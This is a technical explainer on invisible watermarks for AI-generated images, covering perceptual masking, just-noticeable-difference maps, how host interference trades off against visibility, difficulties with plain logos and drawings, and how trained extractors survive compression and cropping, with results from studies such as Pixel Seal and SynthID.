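Designers put most of a provenance watermark in busy areas, such as edges and texture, because people are least likely to see it there. The mark usually doesn't need to escape statistical detectors, and small changes in a texture such as gravel get no special protection from compression. Using busy areas lets designers make the mark stronger, but the image's own variation is also stronger there, which makes the mark harder to read.

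### Visual masking

Texture makes anything added to it harder to see, an effect known as visual masking. Winkler and Süsstrunk measured this effect with 13 observers in *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*. They added a soft-edged patch of random noise to greyscale pictures of flat areas, textures, strong contours and faces. Each observer saw a picture with and without the noise and tried to pick the noisy one. A program adjusted the noise after each answer until it found the faintest level the observer could detect.

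Observers were most sensitive to noise on a plain grey picture. On other pictures, they looked for the spot where the noise was easiest to see. Winkler and Süsstrunk therefore described each picture by the lowest standard deviation of any square of about 9 by 9 pixels in the noisy region. The amount of noise that people overlooked rose roughly as this standard deviation to the power 0.74, so doubling the standard deviation raised that amount by only about two thirds. The relationship is least certain for strongly textured pictures, because the study included few of them.

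Fine noise was harder to see than coarse noise. The least visible kind consisted mostly of waves that repeat every three pixels or less, which are also the waves that JPEG stores least precisely.

### A mask from local variance

A perceptual mask is a map that makes a watermark stronger where the eye notices changes less. Voloshynovskiy, Herrigel and colleagues (1999), in *A Stochastic Approach to Content Adaptive Digital Image Watermarking*, built one from the standard deviation $s$ of the pixels around each point. They first calculated how visible noise would be there,

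$$V = \frac{1}{1+\theta s^2},$$

where $\theta$ is a constant. $V$ is close to 1 in a flat area and close to 0 in a busy one. The embedder then multiplies the watermark pattern by

$$(1-V)\,S + V\,S_1.$$

$S$ is the strength in the busiest areas and $S_1$ is the strength in perfectly flat ones. An $S_1$ of about 3 brightness levels worked for most images. Without the second term, the mark would almost disappear from flat areas.

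Writing $b^2$ for $1/\theta$ and $g$ for $S_1/S$ turns this into $S$ times a mask,

$$M = \frac{s^2+gb^2}{s^2+b^2}.$$

Chaban, Kinakh and colleagues (2026), in *NAWE*, use the mask in this form, with $b = 40$, in a recent watermarking system. The flat-region weight $g$ is the mask's value where there is no variation at all. With $g = 0.1$, a patch of sky with $s = 2$ gets

$$\frac{4+160}{4+1600} \approx 0.10,$$

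and a patch of gravel with $s = 40$ gets

$$\frac{1600+160}{1600+1600} = 0.55.$$

The mark can therefore be about five times as strong in the gravel.

Local variance overstates how well a pixel can hide a mark near a clean edge. If two of the five columns in the 5 by 5 square around a sky pixel near the roofline are dark roof, the standard deviation in the square is about 76, so the mask is 0.81, higher than in the gravel. But the pixel itself is smooth sky, where a strong mark is easy to see.

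Voloshynovskiy and colleagues found that this mask left the watermark very visible on edges. They got better results from a second version, which makes the watermark strong only where the pixel itself differs from its local average. They also cited earlier research on image compression, according to which people notice distortion more readily on edges than in dense texture.

### Brightness and contrast

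A just-noticeable-difference (JND) map estimates the largest change that people would overlook at each pixel. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for one such map, which combines a brightness term and a contrast term.

The brightness term depends on $B$, a weighted average of the 24 pixels surrounding the point in a 5 by 5 square:

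$$L = \begin{cases} 17\left(1-\sqrt{B/127}\right)+3 & \text{if } B \le 127,\\[4pt] \frac{3}{128}(B-127)+3 & \text{if } B > 127. \end{cases}$$

The smallest visible change in brightness is 20 for black, 3 for middle grey and 6 for white. The eye is therefore most sensitive at middle brightness, and dark areas can take the largest changes.

The contrast term depends on $G$, which measures how sharply brightness changes at the pixel. To find it, a program compares the three pixels on the right with the three on the left, counting the middle one twice. It does the same for the pixels below and above, squares the two differences, adds them and takes the square root. The contrast term is

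$$C = \frac{16\,G^{2.4}}{G^2+26^2}.$$

Here is the result for three pixels from the patches in the first section.

| Pixel | Brightness change $G$ | Contrast term, relative to gravel |
|---|---|---|
| Sky, value 182 | 3 | 0.004 |
| Gravel, value 134 | 66 | 1 |
| Roofline, value 43 | 621 | 2.8 |

In the sky, almost the whole allowance comes from the brightness term. At the roofline and in the gravel, the contrast term is larger.

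The two effects overlap, so the map subtracts part of the smaller one:

$$H = L + C - c\,\min(L,C),$$

where $c$ is a constant. For a colour image, the program calculates the map from brightness and doubles it for the blue channel, since people are less sensitive to shifts in blue than in red or green.

Even with this map, Sander and colleagues could see the mark in places, for example as a regular pattern in animal fur. They suggest this may be because the map depends only on the cover image, not on the mark's shape. A faint grid can stand out in random-looking fur where equally strong random noise would not.

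### Host interference

A reader normally has only the marked image, so it has to find the mark among the image's own variation, which acts as noise and is called host interference. In the first section, a simple reader's reliability depended on the mark's strength divided by the picture's standard deviation. The square of this ratio is a convenient measure of evidence because it grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

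In the example above, gravel allows a mark about five times as strong as sky does, but its host interference is twenty times as large. The evidence from one pixel is $(0.102/2)^2$, or about 0.0026, in the sky and $(0.55/40)^2$, or about 0.00019, in the gravel. A reader that simply correlates the image with the pattern therefore gets about fourteen times as much evidence from the sky pixel.

Now suppose a reader could subtract the original picture perfectly, leaving only the mark and editing noise that is equally strong everywhere. The evidence from each pixel would then depend only on the square of the mark's strength there, so the gravel pixel would provide about twenty-nine times as much evidence as the sky pixel.

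| Local standard deviation | Mask | Evidence per pixel, host not removed | Evidence per pixel, host removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 29 |
| 80 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 64 |

(The evidence columns take the value for a standard deviation of 2 as 1.)

The first result doesn't depend on this particular mask. If the relationship Winkler and Süsstrunk measured holds for texture as strong as the gravel, people would tolerate a mark about nine times as strong there as in the sky, but the sky pixel would still provide nearly five times as much evidence to the simple reader. The sky pixel keeps its advantage as long as the exponent in that relationship is below 1, because the tolerated mark then grows more slowly than the host interference.

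A simple reader also loses accuracy by treating all pixels alike. Suppose that each payload bit has 32 sky pixels and 32 gravel pixels, and that the mark changes them by about 1 and 5.5. The ratio formula from the first section gives these accuracies:

| Pixels used | Bit accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sky only | 99.8% |
| Gravel only | 78% |
| Both, with equal weight | 82% |
| Both, weighted by reliability | 99.9% |

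Including the gravel at equal weight does more harm than good, because its variation masks the evidence from the sky. If the reader removed the host image perfectly, leaving noise with a standard deviation of 5 everywhere, the gravel alone would give nearly 100% and the sky alone about 88%.

### What real readers can remove

Real watermark readers fall between these extremes. They estimate the original picture with a denoiser, a program that removes noise from photographs, and subtract that estimate from the received image, which should leave mostly watermark.

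The simplest denoiser in Voloshynovskiy and colleagues' paper is a local filter of the Wiener or Lee type, which works from the average and variance around each pixel. If $y$ is the received pixel, $\bar{y}$ the local average and $v$ the assumed standard deviation of the mark, the reader is left with

$$\frac{v^2}{v^2+s^2}\,(y-\bar{y}).$$

With $v = 5$, the filter keeps 86% of each pixel's deviation from the average for pixels in the sky and 1.5% for those in the gravel. That deviation contains both the mark and the host's variation, and the filter shrinks them together. It therefore gives the noisy gravel a low weight, as in the last row of the table above, but hardly separates the mark from the gravel.

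A better denoiser has to predict the texture. If the sky's remaining variation stayed at 2, the reader would have to reduce the gravel's from 40 to about 11 for the gravel pixel to provide as much evidence as the sky pixel. That means predicting about 93% of the gravel's variance, which may be possible for a brick wall or striped cloth, whose patterns repeat, but seems unlikely for gravel.

Chaban and colleagues compared several denoisers in their watermark reader, on 100 images with a PSNR of 40 dB and 34 kinds and strengths of editing. About 7% of the bits were wrong with a neural denoiser, and about 14% with a 5 by 5 pixel Wiener filter. BM3D, an older non-neural method that compares similar patches across an image, came within about one percentage point of the neural denoisers. The choice of denoiser therefore matters, but the test doesn't give separate results for smooth and textured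 areas, so it doesn't show how close any denoiser came to making textured areas better than smooth ones for carrying the watermark.

Editing also changes how much evidence the sky provides relative to the gravel. If it adds noise with a standard deviation of 7.3 everywhere, sky and gravel pixels provide equal evidence even without host removal. The added noise barely affects the gravel, which was already noisy, but overwhelms the weak mark in the sky. JPEG has a similar effect because it can round a faint pattern in a smooth block to zero.

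The embedder can help too, because it has the original image. With dither modulation, described in the previous section, the original value of a coefficient no longer acts as noise. Neural embedders also receive the original image and train together with their readers, so they may learn to fit the mark to the texture in ways the simple calculation doesn't cover.

### Pixel Seal's mask

Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, describe a neural watermark from Meta that carries 256 bits and uses a JND map. Its embedder works at 256 by 256 pixels, because running the network on millions of pixels would take too much computing power. To mark a larger image, a program

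1. shrinks the image to 256 by 256 pixels and calculates a watermark for the small version;
2. enlarges this watermark to the size of the original image;
3. multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by a JND map of the full-size original;
4. multiplies the result by a strength factor, 0.2 in the final model, and adds it to the original.

In symbols, if $x$ is the original image, $w$ the small watermark and $\alpha$ the strength factor, the marked image is

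$$x_w = x + \alpha\,\bigl(\mathrm{enlarge}(w)\odot \mathrm{JND}(x)\bigr),$$

where $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel.

The order of the steps matters because each value of the small watermark covers a square of 5 by 5 pixels in a 1280 by 1280 image. A strong value meant for the roofline would spread into the sky beside it. The full-size map has a separate value for every pixel, so it weakens the mark where the sky begins.

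Other watermarking methods often train the embedder to keep the average squared difference from the original small. Souček and colleagues object that this measure, like PSNR, ignores where the changes are. They instead trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell marked images from unmarked ones, and trained the embedder to fool it. They also trained the discriminator on larger images, up to 768 pixels on a side, so it could detect flaws that are invisible at 256 by 256.

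The full-size training had a large effect on robustness. Souček and colleagues tested 100 photographs that they had cropped, compressed and changed in brightness. The version with full-size training had a bit accuracy of 0.94, while a version trained entirely at 256 by 256 reached only 0.68, with almost the same PSNR. The two versions also differ in their masks, their discriminators and the edits used in training, so the mask may account for little of the difference.

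Souček and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The table shows results on the same 100 photographs. The visibility score comes from a program trained on people's judgments, and at a score of 1, three quarters of observers would notice a difference from the original. (The paper calls this score "JND" as well, but it is not the JND map.)

| Version | Bit accuracy after combined edits | PSNR | Visibility score |
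|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.94 | 47.0 dB | 0.44 |
| Less strict discriminator | 0.96 | 46.2 dB | 0.56 |
| No discriminator | 0.97 | 44.9 dB | 0.96 |
| No JND map | 0.97 | 43.1 dB | 1.34 |

Removing the map halved the share of wrong bits, from 6% to 3%, but made the mark much easier to see. Because the map only ever weakens the mark, removing it also made the whole mark stronger, with an average squared change about two and a half times as large. That extra strength could explain the improvement by itself, so the result doesn't show that hiding the mark in edges lowers accuracy by three percentage points.

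The other rows suggest that location was not the main cause. The version without the discriminator kept the map and still reached 0.97, with about a third less squared change than the version without the map. With a less strict discriminator, the system reached 0.96 at a visibility score of 0.56 instead of 1.34. A designer who wants more accuracy from Pixel Seal would do better to keep the map and allow a stronger mark. But these are single training runs, and the versions differ in more than the map.

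Wu, Zeng and Lu (2026), in *ARIW-Framework*, report the opposite result for cropping. With a map that set the embedding strength at each pixel, accuracy after cropping was at least 99.7% on three sets of images, compared with 90% to 92% without it. After JPEG compression, the version without the map did slightly better. But they didn't match the embedding strengths of the two versions either, and changing the starting point of the embedding process lowered accuracy after cropping to 86% on one set. The map may therefore have little to do with the difference. The map is also an odd measure of texture, because the program computes it by tracing derivatives back through the embedding network instead of comparing neighbouring pixels.

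### Comparisons at equal strength

A fairer test gives both versions the same PSNR, so that only the location of the changes differs. Equal PSNR means an equal sum of squared changes. If the watermark reader removes the host image perfectly and the remaining noise is the same everywhere, the simple calculation predicts that the total evidence is proportional to that sum, so location should make no difference.

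If the reader can't remove the host, moving the mark into texture greatly reduces the evidence for it. In an image that is half sky and half gravel, with the standard deviations used above, the masked mark provides about one fourteenth of the evidence of a uniform mark with the same PSNR, even when the reader weights every pixel correctly.

By this reasoning, a mask can at best match unmasked embedding at equal PSNR, unless editing destroys more of the mark in smooth areas. A mask helps because it makes the mark less noticeable, so the designer can make the mark stronger.

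*CASIAL* (2026) comes close to a clean test. The table compares a neural watermark with and without a JND map. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, and lower values mean they look more alike.

| Version | PSNR | LPIPS | Average bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without JND map | 40.79 dB | 0.0202 | 99.82% |
| With JND map | 40.82 dB | 0.0074 | 99.40% |

The map reduced the LPIPS difference by almost two thirds. The share of wrong bits more than tripled, from 0.18% to 0.60%, but stayed very low. Without the map, the mark tended to collect in smooth backgrounds, as expected if the network had learned that marks are easier to read there. The small loss of accuracy suggests that host interference has little effect on the trained reader. But with accuracy so close to 100%, a larger difference may appear only with a weaker mark or heavier editing.

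*Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) also adjusted the versions of its method to similar PSNR before comparing them. Adding a JND map greatly reduced visible flaws, and the watermark reader recovered and located the mark about as well as it did without the map. The map worked better than adding an LPIPS penalty or a discriminator during training.

Voloshynovskiy and colleagues had tried something similar in 1999, using denoising as the attack. They embedded a uniform mark at a strength of 10 in a standard test photograph, and marks shaped by their two masks at strengths of 15 or 20, so that every version had a PSNR of 28.3 dB. After denoising, the squared error between the original mark and what was left of it was about a fifth smaller with either mask than with the uniform mark. A denoiser smooths flat areas most, so it makes sense that a mark in texture survives better. But they didn't try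 to read a payload from the denoised images, and a mark that survives in texture can still be hard to read.

PSNR may not be the right thing to hold equal when comparing watermarks. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) fixes it at 42 dB for every method to compare how detectable marks of equal power are. This is a sensible way to compare watermark readers, but it doesn't account for how well a method hides its mark. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026), whose own watermark closely follows a JND map, shows enlarged differences between original and marked images for several methods. Some have visible flaws despite a competitive PSNR.

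A designer who has to keep the mark invisible would learn more from a test at equal visibility. Researchers would strengthen the masked mark until people noticed it as often as the unmasked one, then edit both images and compare the payloads recovered from them. None of these studies ran such a test, but the rows of Pixel Seal's table come closest, and they favour the map.

### Clean edges and statistical detectors

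A perceptual mask and a steganographer's selection channel both avoid smooth sky, but they treat clean edges differently. S-UNIWARD avoids the roofline and concentrates its changes in the gravel, whereas the contrast term of the JND map allows a change almost three times as large at the roofline as in the gravel. Pixel Seal's marks also lie mainly along the edges of objects.

A detector can predict each pixel from the ones above and below it, but the eye doesn't do this. The eye sees a jump of more than 150 brightness levels, and a slight unevenness beside that jump is hard to notice. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues found that a simple mask may overestimate how well edges hide changes, but edges are still a much better place than open sky for a mark that only has to be invisible.

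The two aims also conflict in deep shadow. The JND map's brightness term is about 13 for a flat area with a brightness of 20, compared with about 4 for the sky, so a watermark can be roughly three times as strong in the shadow. A steganographer would avoid both areas, because a flat shadow is as easy to predict as a flat sky.

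## What happens in AI-generated images with few edges and little texture?

An image with few edges and little texture has almost nowhere to hide a watermark. A watermark strong enough to survive compression may be visible, and if a mask weakens it until nobody can see it, little of the signal is left to detect.

Most photographs contain some texture, such as foliage, hair or gravel, but people also ask image generators for logos, icons and cartoons. Gowal and colleagues list several difficult cases for SynthID: logos in a few uniform colours, slow gradients, pixel art, sparse drawings, abstract paintings and black-and-white pictures. Standard image collections rarely include such pictures. *Watermark Anything*, for example, trained its model on 118,000 images from a collection of photographs. A designer who trains and tests a watermark only on photographs may never notice that these other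 pictures are difficult.

### A plain grey square

As described in the previous section, watermarks are easy to read in smooth areas because the picture's own variation hardly interferes with them. A perfectly flat picture should be the easiest to read. If every pixel has the value 128 and the embedder adds a pattern of plus and minus 1, a reader gets every bit right, as long as nobody compresses the file.

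JPEG compression removes the pattern from the plain grey square. The pattern is spread over all 64 DCT coefficients of each block and typically changes each one by about 1. At quality 50, the smallest quantisation step is 10, so the encoder rounds any coefficient with a magnitude below 5 to 0. In an image of gravel, the same pattern pushes some coefficients over a rounding threshold, so a watermark reader that adds up thousands of pixels can still recover part of it.

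To survive in the grey square, the mark has to be concentrated in a few coarse waves, and even then the range between a mark that vanishes and one that shows is narrow. For the coarsest wave that varies both down and across the block, the encoder rounds the coefficient, which is four times the wave's peak, to a multiple of 12. If the peak is 1.4, the coefficient rounds to 0 and the wave disappears. If the peak is 1.6, the coefficient rounds up to 12 and the wave comes back with a peak of 3, which is about the smallest change people notice in flat middle grey, according to the just-noticeable-difference (JND) map from the previous section.

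Other kinds of picture have their own difficulties:

- In a sparse drawing of 512 by 512 pixels, the lines may cover only 2% of the picture. If a mask puts the whole mark there, a 136-bit payload has about 39 pixels per bit instead of about 1,900.
- On a pure white background, every pixel is already at 255 and can't go higher. Half of a plus-and-minus pattern is lost as soon as the embedder adds it.
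- In a black-and-white picture, a mark that is stronger in the blue channel adds a faint tint.
- Pixel art has plenty of sharp edges, but they surround flat squares, and the whole picture may use only 16 colours. A program that reduces the marked picture to the same 16 colours removes a faint mark completely.

### Waves, blobs and grids

*Video Seal* (2024), which introduced Meta's watermark of the same name, compared several neural watermarks and found most of them visible on close inspection in flat areas such as skies. Two older methods tended to leave grids, while TrustMark and Video Seal left wavier patterns. Souček and colleagues likewise describe waves from TrustMark and blobs from Video Seal. The JPEG arithmetic suggests that these patterns appear because training a network to make marks that survive compression favors broad patterns, which are also easier to see than fine noise.

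Sander and colleagues could see their watermark in fur and in very white and very dark areas. The JND map's brightness term may contribute to its visibility in the white and dark areas, because it allows larger changes in white and black than in middle grey. A flat white or black background therefore gets a much stronger mark than a flat grey one.

Weakening the whole mark has a drawback. Sander and colleagues varied the strength of their 32-bit mark and then cropped, brightened and compressed the images.

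| Strength | PSNR | Bit accuracy after the edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.1 dB | 71.0% |
| 1.5 | 40.7 dB | 84.3% |
| 2 (default) | 38.3 dB | 88.8% |
| 3 | 34.8 dB | 91.9% |

Halving the watermark's default strength raises the share of wrong bits from 11% to 29%. If a designer has to use the lower setting to keep the mark invisible on logos, photographs get the weaker mark too, even though the stronger one wouldn't show on them. A trained embedder can adapt to each picture, which should reduce this loss. But Gowal and colleagues report that demanding high quality on images with little structure lowers robustness overall, though they don't say by how much.

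### Leaving some pictures unmarked

Gowal and colleagues suggest not watermarking certain images, such as nearly uniform ones, which they say simple statistics can identify. They say this can significantly improve the balance between quality and robustness. They present it as an option and do not say whether Google uses it or where the cut-off would be.

Very simple pictures also pose a security problem, because an attacker can guess what they looked like before marking. If a logo has a plain white background, every background pixel should be 255, so subtracting 255 reveals that part of the mark. The attacker could then try to copy the mark onto a real photograph, or erase it by filling the background with white. SynthID's training discourages copying by tying each mark to its picture, but that doesn't prevent erasure. Plain pictures do make it harder to obscure the mark with noise, because,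 as *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) notes, a smooth, single-coloured image has fewer places to hide such changes than a detailed one.

Leaving plain pictures unmarked conflicts with the aim of marking everything. Gowal and colleagues write that SynthID must mark all of Google's current and future AI-generated content, and that this consistency makes watermarking promising against misinformation. If plain pictures were exempt, an image without a mark could have come from somewhere else, lost its mark, or been too plain to receive one.

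A detector could run the same filter and label an image too plain to judge, but editing can make the filter's result wrong. Someone may crop a marked photograph down to its sky, which the filter would then classify as too plain to carry a mark. Someone may also paste an unmarked gradient behind a detailed picture from another source, and the filter would classify the result as detailed enough to carry a mark, although it never had one.

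How much this matters depends on the cut-off. A plain gradient is unlikely to mislead anyone, but a fake company logo or a sketched map could. A simple measure of overall variation wouldn't single out logos. A logo made of a black disc covering a tenth of a white square has a standard deviation of about 76, nearly twice that of the gravel in the previous section, although almost every small area of it is flat. A filter that exempted nearly uniform images would therefore leave most of the difficult images to be watermarked. A filter that counted flat areas would exempt them, but also many diagrams and pages of text that people may want to trace.

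### What the raters saw

Gowal and colleagues tested watermark visibility on the kinds of pictures people ask generators for. They wrote prompts in 25 categories and used Google's Imagen 2 to generate 1,000 images, four per prompt, at 1536 by 1536 pixels. The categories include logos, pixel art, flat art, line drawings and simple shapes as well as photographs and paintings. One prompt asked for "a smooth white pyramid on a white floor".

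Each rater saw only one version of an image, marked or unmarked, and looked for visible flaws. This is close to real use, since people who see a generated image rarely have an unmarked copy for comparison. The researchers first showed the raters examples of flaws caused by watermarks and by generators. They also mixed in ten images with obvious flaws and discarded the ratings of anyone who recognised fewer than 70% of them.

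Raters gave 5,000 ratings of marked images and 5,000 of unmarked ones for each watermarking method. Generators produce flaws of their own, so the result for each method is the difference between the artefact rates of marked and unmarked images. SynthID-O had the smallest difference, followed by Video Seal 1.0, Microsoft's InvisMark and Watermark Anything. StegaStamp, an older and very robust watermark, had the largest.

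The difference in flaw rates between marked and unmarked images understates how often a watermark is visible. Suppose raters find flaws in 30% of unmarked images, and a watermark adds a visible flaw to 10% of all images at random. Some of those images already had flaws, so the flaw rate rises by only 7 percentage points, to 37%.

The published result is also an average over all the categories. Logos, pixel art, flat art, line drawings and shapes make up a fifth of the images. A watermark that spoiled a quarter of these images and no others would score 5 percentage points, the same as one that spoiled 5% of images of every kind. Results for each category would be imprecise, since each has only about 200 ratings of marked images per method. If raters found flaws in a fifth of the unmarked images, chance could easily produce a difference of 8 percentage points within a category.

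Google was also testing its own product, and the SynthID team had tracked difficult images throughout development. But the team's internal test was stricter than the published one. Team members compared the marked and unmarked versions side by side, could zoom in, and knew what earlier marks looked like. The target was for them to pick the marked version no more than about 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Gowal and colleagues add that every method except SynthID did poorly when trained raters compared nearly identical pairs this way.

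### Why PSNR disagreed with the raters

Two methods, TrustMark-Q and Video Seal 0.0, did well on computed quality scores but poorly with the raters. Souček and colleagues used the same prompts to make 1,000 images with Meta's generator, at 1280 by 1280 pixels. The table shows their scores beside the judgments of Google's raters. As in the previous section, a lower visibility score is better, and 1 means that most observers would notice a difference.

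| Method | PSNR | Visibility score | Google's raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal 0.0 | 53.7 dB | 1.07 | Poor |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 48.7 dB | 0.45 | Second best |
| InvisMark | 46.6 dB | 0.26 | Third |
| TrustMark-Q | 43.3 dB | 1.66 | Poor |
| Watermark Anything | 41.4 dB | 0.95 | Fourth |

Video Seal 0.0 has by far the best PSNR because its artefacts are small. Suppose a watermark brightens one square patch of sky, 135 pixels wide, by 5 levels in a 1280 by 1280 image and changes nothing else. The patch covers about 1% of the image, so the average squared change is only 0.28 and the PSNR is 53.7 dB. If a second watermark changes 84% of the pixels by 1 level in a fine random pattern, its PSNR is lower, at 48.9 dB, even though most people would see the patch first.

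Another common score, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and averages the results over the image, so a few bad windows hardly affect it either. Video Seal 0.0 also came first on SSIM, at 0.9989 out of 1. Its developers had warned that its artefacts could annoy viewers even when PSNR and SSIM were very high.

Unlike PSNR, which ignores where the changes are, the visibility score separates the methods much as Google's raters did, with the two poor ones at the bottom. This is encouraging, but Meta trained the score on its own user study, and five methods are too few to settle the matter. Gowal and colleagues seem unsure how bad the usual scores are. In the text they write that the scores tend to agree with people but miss obvious flaws, especially small ones, but in a caption they report little correlation.

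### Do marks last as well in plain pictures?

There is very little evidence on how well watermarks survive in these images. The studies discussed here don't report survival separately for images with different amounts of texture.

Fernandez addresses such images most directly, in discussing a 48-bit watermark that the image generator itself adds. He says some bits were read incorrectly even in unedited images, mainly because certain images, such as very uniform ones, are hard to mark. He doesn't report accuracy separately for these images.

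Souček and colleagues tested several watermarks on their generated images and on 100 photographs. The generated set contains many more plain pictures, so comparing the two sets gives a rough indication of how watermarks fare in plain images. The combined edits are cropping, a brightness change and JPEG compression.

| Method | Compression, generated | Compression, photographs | Combined edits, generated | Combined edits, photographs |
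|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| InvisMark | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Watermark Anything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| TrustMark-Q | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Bit accuracy is usually a little lower on the generated images, as one would expect if plain images lose more of the watermark. But the two sets also differ in other ways, and Pixel Seal did slightly better on the generated images after cropping and similar changes of shape.

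A small drop in average accuracy could also come from a large drop in some images. Suppose a fifth of the generated images are plain, and Pixel Seal reads the rest as well as it reads photographs, with an accuracy of 0.94 after combined edits. For the overall average to be 0.91, the plain images would have to average 0.79. A detector that knew the 256-bit payload would still find the watermark easily, but one that had to read an unknown payload would get about 54 bits wrong.

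Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, similarly warn about averages because the same setting, such as JPEG quality 50, damages some images more than others. With video compression, the differences between images are large.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested Pixel Seal and Video Seal on six video clips. At their default strengths, both passed the test on average, but each failed on one clip. Those two clips, *crowd run* and *aspen*, are busy scenes, so a mark can fail in busy pictures as well as plain ones.

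The tests of SynthID's visibility and robustness used different sets of images. Gowal and colleagues measured robustness on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, because they consider realistic content the most likely source of misinformation. They don't report how often the watermark on a logo or line drawing survives the same edits.

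## How does an extractor find the mark after an image is cropped or resized?

Like the secret messages described earlier, a watermark can become unreadable when a crop shifts the remaining pixels. The simple decoder from the first section multiplies each pixel by a plus or minus sign and adds up the results. If someone cuts one column off the left side, the decoder multiplies every pixel by the sign meant for its neighbour. Neighbouring signs are unrelated, so the total comes out near zero even though almost all of the mark is still there. *Estimation of geometric transformation matrices using grid-shaped pilot signals* (2026) describes this as losing the mark's coordinates, whereas compression or noise degrades the mark itself.

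A decoder could try every possible position, scale and angle, but it would risk finding a mark in an unmarked image. 100 shifts in each direction, 20 scales and 20 angles already give 4 million combinations. Under the rule from the first section, which accepts 75 matching bits out of 100, testing them all on an unmarked image would produce about one accidental match on average.

Most designers avoid making the extractor search for the mark's position and scale. They train the extractor on cropped and resized images, add a pattern that shows how the image was shifted or resized, or repeat the whole message in every small area. Some put the mark into the starting noise of a diffusion model, before the picture has any edges.

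### Training through simulated edits

In a neural watermark, one network (the embedder) adds the mark and another (the extractor) reads it. *HiDDeN* (2018) trained the two together, applying simulated damage to the marked image before the extractor read it, and most neural watermarks since then have used the same approach.

1. A program picks an image and a random payload, and the embedder adds the payload to the image.
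2. The program applies a random edit, such as a crop, a resize or JPEG compression.
3. The extractor estimates, for each bit, the probability that it is 1.
4. The program compares these estimates with the true payload and adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the error.

Gowal and colleagues write the objective for SynthID's payload as

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,c,\tau}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(g(\tau(f(x,c))),\,c\bigr)\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x,c))\le\epsilon.$$

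Here $f$ is the embedder, $g$ is the extractor, $x$ is the image, $c$ is the payload and $\tau$ is the edit. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the extractor is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random images, payloads and edits. The visible difference $d$ between the original and the marked image must stay below a limit $\epsilon$. SynthID's detector detects only whether a mark is present. Its objective is similar but also includes unmarked images with the same edits.

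Cross-entropy is a common loss. If the true bit is 1 and the extractor gives that value a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The loss rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 2.3 at 0.1.

Training favours patterns that carry each bit in many places and that the extractor can recognise wherever they end up, even though the formula has no term for edges or positions. If the embedder put a bit in only one corner, every crop that removed that corner would increase the loss.

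The training objective averages over edits, so the mark can still fail under an edit that was rare or missing in training. Gowal and colleagues found that researchers often overlook even simple edits, such as flips and small rotations.

The limit on visibility also makes training unstable, because the easiest way to keep a mark invisible is to add nothing. Souček and colleagues therefore first trained Pixel Seal to make visible marks that the extractor could read, then added the discriminator and gradually reduced the marks' strength.

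### Training through JPEG

The program adjusts the embedder using a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each marked pixel were slightly brighter. The gradient is easy to compute for cropping and resizing because a pixel that the crop removes has no effect on the loss, and a pixel that resizing averages with three others has a quarter of its former effect.

*Robust Spatial-spread Deep Neural Image Watermarking* (2020) calls rounding the main inconvenience of JPEG, because the embedder gets no useful information from its gradient. With a quantisation step of 12, for example, JPEG turns every coefficient between 6 and 18 into 12. Raising a coefficient from 15 to 15.1 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. At 18 the result jumps to 24, and the gradient is undefined.

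*HiDDeN* replaced JPEG with two imitations during training. One zeroes a fixed group of fine-detail coefficients, and the other zeroes coefficients at random, most often those that JPEG rounds most coarsely. Networks trained on either imitation also performed well under real JPEG compression at quality 50. But *A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021) points out that imitations need careful design and full knowledge of the edit, and may still fail against the real edit.

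The survey prefers a method that uses real JPEG compression and ignores it when calculating the gradient. Souček and colleagues use this method, called a straight-through estimator, for Pixel Seal:

$$\tilde{x}_w = x_w + \mathrm{nograd}\bigl(T(x_w)-x_w\bigr).$$

$T(x_w)$ is the marked image after JPEG compression, and "nograd" means the program treats the bracketed term as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient.

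Suppose a coefficient is 17.9 and JPEG turns it into 12. The difference is −5.9, so the extractor gets 17.9 − 5.9 = 12, as it would from a real file. When the program computes the gradient, it keeps −5.9 fixed, as if raising the coefficient by 0.1 would raise the result by 0.1. If a higher value would help the extractor, the embedder learns to raise the coefficient. Once the coefficient passes 18, JPEG returns 24. The assumed gradient is wrong almost everywhere, but it usually points in a useful direction.

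### Realigning the image

Synchronisation means working out how an image's geometry has changed and undoing the change before reading the mark. In *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking*, Fernandez, Souček and colleagues (2025) built a separate tool for this, SyncSeal, and tested existing watermarks with and without it. The table shows the watermarks' bit accuracy.

| Watermark | No edit | Flip | Rotation by 30° | 50% crop | 50% crop, realigned |
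|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIN | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| MBRS | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| TrustMark | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Watermark Anything | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

CIN and MBRS were trained on cropped images, but the remaining part of each image stayed in its original position on a black background. Fernandez and colleagues call this "fake cropping". It removes part of the mark without moving the rest, so the networks never learned to find a mark that had moved.

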